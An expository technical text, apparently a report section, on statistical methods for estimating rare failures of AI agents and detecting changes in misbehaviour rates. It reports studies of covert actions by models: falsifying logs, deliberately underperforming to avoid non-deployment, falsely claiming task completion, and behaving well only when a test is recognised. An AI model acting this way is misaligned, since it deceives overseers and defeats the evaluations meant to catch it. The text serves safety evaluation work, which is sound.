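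The formula can greatly underestimate the success rate because it counts a step as 1/2 at best, even if every action the agent might take would have worked. A task with 20 trivial steps therefore gets an estimate of at most one in a million. Højmark and colleagues compare the method with importance sampling, which also draws from a distribution that produces the event more often than normal. Importance sampling corrects for this by multiplying each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of the outcome under the agent and q(x) is its probability under the altered distribution. When almost every action works, the expert's choice changes little, so the correct factor is close to 1.

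### Both methods on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the two methods on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, such as debugging a script and using its output in a calculation. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o attempted every task 100 times in full and 100 times from each milestone. Attempts at later milestones started from the model's own successful runs at the previous one.

The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. One counted only runs that submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order, and the other checked only the final answer. Expert best-of-N had three runs per task, and an expert chose among 16 proposed actions at each step. The table's figures are percentages.

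| Task | Final answer correct | All milestones correct | Milestone estimate | Its 97.5% upper bound | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a script twice | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Debug a program | 40 | 30 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 5.0 |
| Marathon pace | 25 | 20 | 17.6 | 23.2 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence | 76 | 72 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48 | 38 | 31.7 | 39.8 | 1.7 |
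| Scavenger hunt in folders | 79 | 46 | 39.2 | 47.7 | 0.4 |
| Food sales | 95 | 73 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci calculation | 29 | 27 | 24.8 | 32.8 | 1.7 |
| Freon volume | 91 | 58 | 55.6 | 64.9 | 0.2 |
| Repeated doubling | 96 | 96 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 0.4 |

The observed success rate exceeded the upper bound on only one of the ten tasks when all milestones had to be correct, but on seven when only the final answer counted. Luck could explain the gaps on three of those seven (marathon pace, Collatz and Secret Santa), because an observed rate from 100 runs has a standard error of 4 to 5 points on those tasks. The gaps on the other four are too large for luck to explain. On average, the milestone method predicted a success rate of 44%, and the models got the final answer right 58% of the time.

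Expert best-of-N estimates were far too low on every task. The models solved the doubling task in 96% of runs, but the estimate was 0.4%. That is 1/2⁸, the value for an expert who picks the first proposal eight times in a row. The researchers also left out expert-assisted runs that failed, which can only have raised the estimates.

Nine of the ten tasks had success rates above 20%, high enough for an evaluator to measure by running full episodes. Only the script task had rare successes, and its milestone estimate was about 30 times lower than the observed rate.

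### Other routes and other starting points

The milestone method underestimates the success rate when there are several routes to the goal, because it counts only one and the true rate is the sum over all of them. An agent debugging a large program can often fix the faults in several orders, and it may skip a milestone or guess its answer. On the freon task and the scavenger hunt, a third of all runs reached the right answer without passing every milestone in order. The method suits tasks with only one sensible sequence of steps, such as installing Bitcoin software, creating a wallet and then generating an address.

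The prepared states can also differ from those an agent reaches by itself. Only seven of the 100 runs passed the first milestone of the script task, all with poor work, and the runs at the second milestone started from that work. When they started from a solution written by a person, the estimate for the task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. The model must have passed the second milestone more than half the time from the person's solution, but hardly ever from its own.

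A tidy starting point can make an agent look more capable than it is, and an unfamiliar one could make it look less capable. Evaluators can't avoid this by reusing the agent's own work if the agent never passes the first milestone, as happened on "Implement paper".

It is unclear how far off the script estimate was, because the 1% success rate for runs with all milestones correct comes from a single success in 100 runs. A model with a true success rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in 100 runs 26% of the time.

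### From one attempt to many

An agent that fails can often try again. In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked what a record with no successes implies about an agent that makes B attempts, each at a single milestone. The answer depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose there are k milestones and each attempt succeeds with probability p.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. Any particular stretch of k consecutive attempts consists only of successes with probability pᵏ, and B attempts contain B − k + 1 such stretches. Adding up their probabilities gives

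risk if failures erase all progress ≤ (B − k + 1)pᵏ ≈ Bpᵏ

If the agent keeps its progress, the k successes can be spread over any of the B attempts. There are C(B, k) ways to choose k attempts, and those k all succeed with probability pᵏ. For large B, C(B, k) is close to Bᵏ/k!, so

risk if progress is kept ≤ C(B, k)pᵏ ≈ (Bp)ᵏ/k!

The sums count some outcomes more than once, but this hardly matters if B is large and Bpᵏ (in the first case) or Bp (in the second) is small. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second.

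Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this reasoning to the forty failures on "Implement paper". If the agent has the same success rate p at all four milestones, the probability of forty failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 2.5% gives p = 8.8%. Among all combinations of rates that make the record at least this probable, equal rates give the largest product, p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. (This is a tighter bound than 1 in 2,700 from the same failures, because it uses a confidence level instead of starting from equally likely success rates.)

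When failures erase all progress, keeping the risk of completing the task at or below 1% requires (B − 3)p⁴ ≤ 0.01, which allows 169 attempts. A computer search over all compatible combinations of rates raised the limit to 185. The formula's limit is too low because it counts every attempt as a possible start of a new streak, although some attempts continue a streak that later fails.

If the agent keeps its progress, the same record covers only ten attempts. At p = 8.8%, the probability of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. Even saving progress once, after the second milestone, lowers the number from 169 to 20 by the same kind of count.

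More testing helps much less when the agent keeps its progress. The table shows how many attempts can be made, after a record of only failures, with 97.5% confidence that the risk is at most 1%.

| Failed runs at each of four milestones | Attempts covered if failures erase progress | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

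Doubling the number of runs roughly halves the largest p compatible with the results, which cuts p⁴ about 16-fold. This allows about 16 times as many attempts in the first case but only twice as many in the second, where the risk depends on Bp. An intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so the right-hand column is often more relevant for network attacks.

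### The assumption behind the multiplication

These guarantees require that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than from the prepared state, whatever the agent has tried before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the test can't check it because every run starts from scratch. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes. The guarantees also fail if the agent finds a route around a milestone.

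It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. Suppose an agent adopts a certain plan at the outset 8.8% of the time, by chance, and every attempt succeeds with the plan and none without it. A fresh run from any prepared state then succeeds 8.8% of the time, so forty failures are barely compatible with this agent. But the agent completes all four milestones in 8.8% of its campaigns, with one attempt at each, while multiplying the four rates gives 1 in 16,600.

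Without the assumption, forty failures at milestones therefore provide no more information than forty failed full episodes. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a similar result for software reliability. If a system fails only when all its components fail together, and those failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the components separately is no better than testing the whole system.

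Evaluators can at least look for large violations by letting the agent retry with its memory intact, letting it continue from states it reached by itself, and running some full episodes. If a hidden circumstance like the plan made 8.8% of episodes succeed, 33 full episodes would have a 95% chance of including a success. But evaluators would most likely miss a violation that raises the success rate from one in a million to one in a thousand.

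### Splitting in simulations

Physicists have estimated rare events from intermediate states since at least 1951, when Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described a way to simulate the passage of particles through matter. The technique is called splitting. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies it to failures in simulated communication networks. In a simple version, an evaluator would:

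1. Choose a measure of progress towards the event, and several levels of it.
2. Run N simulations until each either reaches the first level or ends, and save the complete state of those that reach it.
3. Start N new runs from randomly chosen saved states and continue them to the next level.
4. Repeat this up to the event itself, and multiply the fractions that reached each level.

The formula is the same as for milestones, but the starting states come from the simulation's own runs, in the proportions those runs produce. A successful run can also take any route, as long as its progress eventually shows up in the measure. Højmark and colleagues recommend that evaluators of agents draw on these methods. Their own experiment partly did so, since each later milestone started from the model's own work.

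The number of copies has to match the difficulty of the levels. If one run in ten reaches the next level and each of those is split into only five copies, the number of runs halves at every level and soon falls to zero. With 20 copies, the number of runs doubles at every level, and so does the computation. According to *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026), a 1999 analysis by Paul Glasserman and colleagues suggests keeping the expected number of runs stable.

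Adaptive versions set the levels during the simulation, based on how far the runs have progressed. The climate study *Quantification of the cascading tipping probability from the AMOC to the Amazon* (2025) replaces the runs that lag behind with branches of the leading ones. If K of N runs are replaced, it multiplies the weight of each remaining run by (N − K)/N so that the extra copies don't inflate the estimate.

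However, copies share the same history, so they aren't independent. In the worst case, only one run reaches a level and all later runs descend from it.

### Splitting with language models

Published tests of splitting on language models appear to cover only models working without tools. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many texts in parallel and pause at regular intervals to sort the unfinished texts into groups. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations, which share the group's total weight. A small group of unusual texts is thus sampled more heavily without counting for more in the final estimate, which is unbiased however the texts are grouped.

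The precision depends on the grouping. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and a classifier rated about one in 80,000 continuations toxic. The best grouping used the model's internal activations early in the story and the classifier's score later on, which made each sample worth 2.2 ordinary samples. Grouping by the classifier's score alone made each sample worth only 0.4, probably because the start of a story rarely shows whether it will turn toxic. Random grouping made each sample worth 0.2.

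Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation of the estimates was larger than the probability they were estimating. Liu and colleagues tried many groupings, so the standard deviation reported for the best one is probably too low.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular token, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The method splits internal activations instead of texts, and generates new activations from a fitted distribution. If that distribution differs from the distribution of real activations, the estimate is biased, just as unrealistic prepared states bias a milestone estimate.

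Agents that use tools present two main obstacles. The evaluator has to copy the whole environment along with the conversation, which is feasible for a virtual machine but not for a live website or a person who answers emails. The evaluator also needs a good measure of progress. The ideal measure is an exact value function for the event, but Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that its value at the start of the episode is the probability the evaluator wants to know.

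Evaluators can count the steps an agent completes in a cyber range, but they have a much harder time judging how close an agent is to deleting important data when it hasn't yet done anything wrong.

Yang and colleagues use importance sampling, which doesn't need levels. They alter the model's weights so that it produces the event more often, then correct each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and altered models. In tests on whether certain tokens appear in a text, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, this took on average less than 1/800 of the computation of ordinary sampling, including the computation used to alter the model. With 128 samples from GPT-2 per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. For harmful answers, which are more common, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model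 Output Distributions* (2026) reports that importance sampling gives reliable estimates with a tenth of the usual number of samples.

The correction multiplies one ratio per token, so it becomes unstable over long episodes. If every ratio is 1% too high, the weight of a 1,000-token text is too high by a factor of about 21,000, and an agent's episode can run to millions of tokens. Yang and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside evaluators of commercial agents rarely have.

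Splitting needs only the ability to save and resume an episode. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies a related technique to agents whose internals are hidden, but does so to improve their performance rather than to measure how often they fail.

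## Detecting a change in how often an agent misbehaves

Developers also need to know whether training has changed how often a model misbehaves. In 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming on a test, by teaching it to reason about a written set of principles before acting. On test tasks that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from about 13% to 0.4%.

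The researchers used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. In one, the agent must log a value that exceeds a limit and comes under pressure to falsify it. In another, it learns that a high score on a quiz will prevent its deployment. A third tests whether the agent falsely claims to have finished an impossible programming task.

### Counting misbehaviours rather than episodes

The sample-size formula for success rates also works for misbehaviour. The table assumes independent episodes, 5% significance and 80% power.

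| Rates to tell apart | Episodes per model | Expected misbehaviours |
|---|---|---|
| 13% and 0.4% | 61 | 8 and 0.2 |
| 13% and 6.5% | 325 | 42 and 21 |
| 0.9% and 0.4% | 4,050 | 36 and 16 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | 11,700 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.04% and 0.02% | 117,600 | 47 and 23 |

A fall as large as o3's is easy to detect. (The normal curve is a little optimistic for such small counts, and Fisher's exact test has about 76% power with 61 episodes.) Showing that a further round of training had halved the remaining 0.4% would take almost 200 times as many episodes. When both rates are low, the formula simplifies to

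n per model ≈ 7.84(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

If p₂ is half of p₁, this is 47/p₁. Detecting a halving therefore takes about 47 misbehaviours from the worse model, which require more episodes to collect when misbehaviour is rarer.

The third row is an example from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), which points out that many published changes in misbehaviour are about this small. Some come from evaluations with only eight questions, and so only eight independent units.

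Scenarios differ greatly in how much misbehaviour they provoke. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that the released version of o3, without the training against covert actions, misbehaved in 10.8% of episodes in the quiz scenario and 0.7% in the log scenario. If half of all scenarios had the first rate and half the second, the correlation between episodes from one scenario would be about 0.047. Even with so small a correlation, 1,000 episodes from each of 12 scenarios would have a design effect of 48, so the 12,000 episodes would estimate the general rate only as well as 250 independent ones.

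Testing both models on the same scenarios removes some of this noise, but the change can vary between scenarios. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in the log scenario but rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in the quiz scenario. The average of the two fell from 48% to 6%, so the average alone would not show the sixfold rise in the quiz scenario.

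### Showing that two models are equally safe

Suppose an old and a new model each misbehave in 4 of 1,000 episodes. The observed difference is zero, but its 90% interval is roughly ±0.46 percentage points, so the new model could still misbehave twice as often as the old one. A non-significant difference therefore doesn't show that the two rates are equal.

An equivalence test can support the claim that two models are about equally safe. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. If each test has a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

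If two models both misbehave in 0.4% of episodes, an equivalence test needs about 17,000 episodes per model to have an 80% chance of showing that their rates differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. A developer who only has to show that the new model's rate is less than 0.2 points higher than the old one's can drop one of the two tests that equivalence requires, which reduces the number to about 12,300. With a margin of 1 point, about 500 would be enough, but a model whose rate had tripled to 1.2% could then pass. The margin should be set in the evaluation plan before the first episode is run.

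Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, tested whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. A language model graded answers to 220 prompts from 1 to 7, and Kaplan set a margin of 0.3 points in advance, within which a difference would count as too small to matter. One method provably leaves the probabilities of a model's outputs unchanged, apart from rounding, yet on a Llama model it scored 0.14 points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. This difference is statistically significant but too small to matter by Kaplan's standard, since the 90% interval, about −0.25 to −0.03, lies within the margin.

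### An instrument for changes in disposition

In October 2026, Kaplan adapted this method to detect changes in a model's disposition, meaning its stable behavioral tendencies. Thirty questions test whether the model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't require, and 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. Another 35 prompts are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A second language model classifies the replies.

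To produce changes of known strength, Kaplan trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The instrument compares how two versions of a model reply to the same wording of each question, and calculates the error by resampling whole questions. Replies to different wordings of the same question were similar, which raised the variance of a comparison up to threefold.

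Each version also answers every question twice. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so any difference between them is noise, and its size shows how large a change can appear by chance. On the questions about resources, the 95% interval for this difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

On these questions, the smallest detectable difference was about 3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for the Llama model, whose answers varied more. The classifier's inconsistency caused only 2 to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would improve precision more than a better classifier would.

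When three-quarters of the medical answers it was trained on were harmful, Qwen with reasoning gave the desired answer 1.2 points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. The 90% interval for this difference lay within ±3 points. Kaplan calculated this bound after the experiments, whereas the margin in the earlier study was fixed in advance. The bound therefore shows which changes the data rule out, but it isn't a test against a preset margin. It also leaves out differences between servers, which shifted readings of the unmodified model by up to about 3 points.

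More importantly, the bound applies only to the tested settings. With reasoning switched off, the same trained model gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often than the version trained on correct advice. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so an evaluator has to test every setting the claim of equal safety is meant to cover.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

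Even a test with no misbehaviour at all contains some information about rare failures, because some queries come closer to causing one than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast what will happen over many more queries than they test. They estimate the probability p that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

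score = −ln(−ln p)

One method is to take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line shows how high the worst query is likely to score in a larger sample.

For example, suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. On the straight line, the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the worst query in 10,000 would have a failure probability of 10⁻². The worst in 100,000 would have one of 10⁻¹, even though the model would almost certainly have passed the test.

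In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make them. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of a harmful response to the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

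The method assumes that the highest scores follow a Gumbel tail, which makes the line straight. Many common distributions have such a tail, but ten points can't confirm that the line stays straight far beyond the data. If one query in 50,000 contains an unusual trigger for misbehaviour, a sample of 1,000 queries will probably not include the trigger, and the other scores may show no sign of it. Jones and colleagues also assume that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which fails when attackers adapt.

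Extending the method to agents would take a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probability of a specific answer directly from the model, without sampling. An agent's misbehaviour can take many forms over a long episode, so the evaluator would have to run each scenario many times to estimate p. Even then, the evaluator could use a forecast with a tenfold error to identify a serious risk, but not to tell whether training had halved a rate of 0.4%.

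### When the grader errs more often than the agent misbehaves

A language model usually decides whether an episode contains misbehaviour. If θ is the true rate, the rate it reports is on average

reported rate = θ × share of misbehaviour caught + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate

Suppose the grader catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 1% of clean episodes. A true rate of 0.4% then appears as 1.36%, and almost three-quarters of the flags are false. A true rate of 0.2% appears as 1.18%. Telling the two apart takes about 62,000 episodes per model, instead of 11,700 with a grader that makes no errors.

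By the same formula, if the reported rate is 0.4%, like o3's after training, the grader's false-positive rate can be at most about 0.4%. If that rate was the same before and after training, false positives can't explain the fall from 13%. But they could account for much of the remaining 0.4%, so a further fall in misbehavior might be impossible to detect.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) solves the equation for θ:

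θ = (reported rate − false-positive rate)/(share caught − false-positive rate)

The correction depends on how accurately the false-positive rate is estimated. If people label 1,000 episodes as clean and the grader wrongly flags 1% of them, the standard error of that estimate is 0.31 percentage points, more than the difference between the two models. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes this uncertainty in a test of whether a failure rate is below a limit. With this grader and 1,000 labelled clean episodes, a model would pass a 1% limit only if its corrected rate was below about 0.4%, however many episodes the grader scored.

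Kaplan argues that a grader's errors cancel in a comparison if they are the same for both versions. But a grader that wrongly flags 1% of the old model's clean episodes and 1.2% of the new one's creates a difference of about 0.2 percentage points between equally safe models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger discrepancies when language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Applying the same correction to both models made the better one appear worse, and the resulting interval excluded the true value. Evaluators therefore need to measure the grader's errors separately for each model.

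At low rates, people can check every flag. In the example, 11,700 episodes would produce about 160 flags. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. Every flagged episode they reviewed by hand was a false alarm, usually because the model had a reasonable justification for a poor choice. Without this check, they would have reported a low but non-zero rate of sabotage.

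Better graders reduce the work of detecting a change. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe a school AI service where only 0.6% of flags were correct. They raised this to 49% by choosing a suitable model for each grader, softening the grading rules and requiring repeated gradings to all agree. Stricter flagging can miss more real misbehaviour, so they also tested each grader on 12 to 79 obvious violations, and every grader caught all of its cases. However, a grader that misses a quarter of such cases could still catch 12 out of 12 by chance, and subtle violations are harder to catch.

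### When the agent recognizes the test

Suppose an agent recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves 4% of the time in the other tests and in real use. Its measured rate of misbehavior is 0.4%, a tenth of its rate in real use. Running more test episodes would only make the 0.4% estimate more precise.

This may partly explain the low rate in the covert-action study. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models in that study often mentioned the evaluation in their reasoning, and removing this awareness reliably increased misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

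Counting such remarks gives only a partial measure. In the log scenario, the share of episodes in which o3 reasoned about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% as its misbehaviour fell. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or just to stop mentioning such thoughts. Recognising a test also doesn't always change a model's behaviour. In one of Kaplan's experiments, the model mentioned on 75% of questions that it was being tested, but its answers did not shift measurably.

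A more realistic environment makes a test harder to recognize, but the task itself can still reveal it. Souly and colleagues imitated a real coding tool so closely that models could barely distinguish ordinary tasks in it from real use. When asked, the models could still recognize the sabotage scenarios as tests, because such sensitive situations are rare in ordinary work.

OpenAI has therefore tried testing models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), take conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and grade that reply. The new model showed signs of thinking it was being tested about as often as it did in real use. Because the conversations are a random sample of real traffic, the misbehaviour rate in the new replies is also a direct forecast of the rate after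 release.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after its release. Across this and earlier releases, rates of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and they correctly predicted the direction of 12. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, their forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. In the worst forecast, they predicted that the model would call a search tool as if it were a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

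Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated environment differed from the real one. This is a particular problem for agents, whose actions depend on files, websites and other tools that may have changed since the original conversation. Outside evaluators have the further problem that they can't see private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the forecasts with public chats from 2023 and 2024, and the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most typical of agents than for other kinds.
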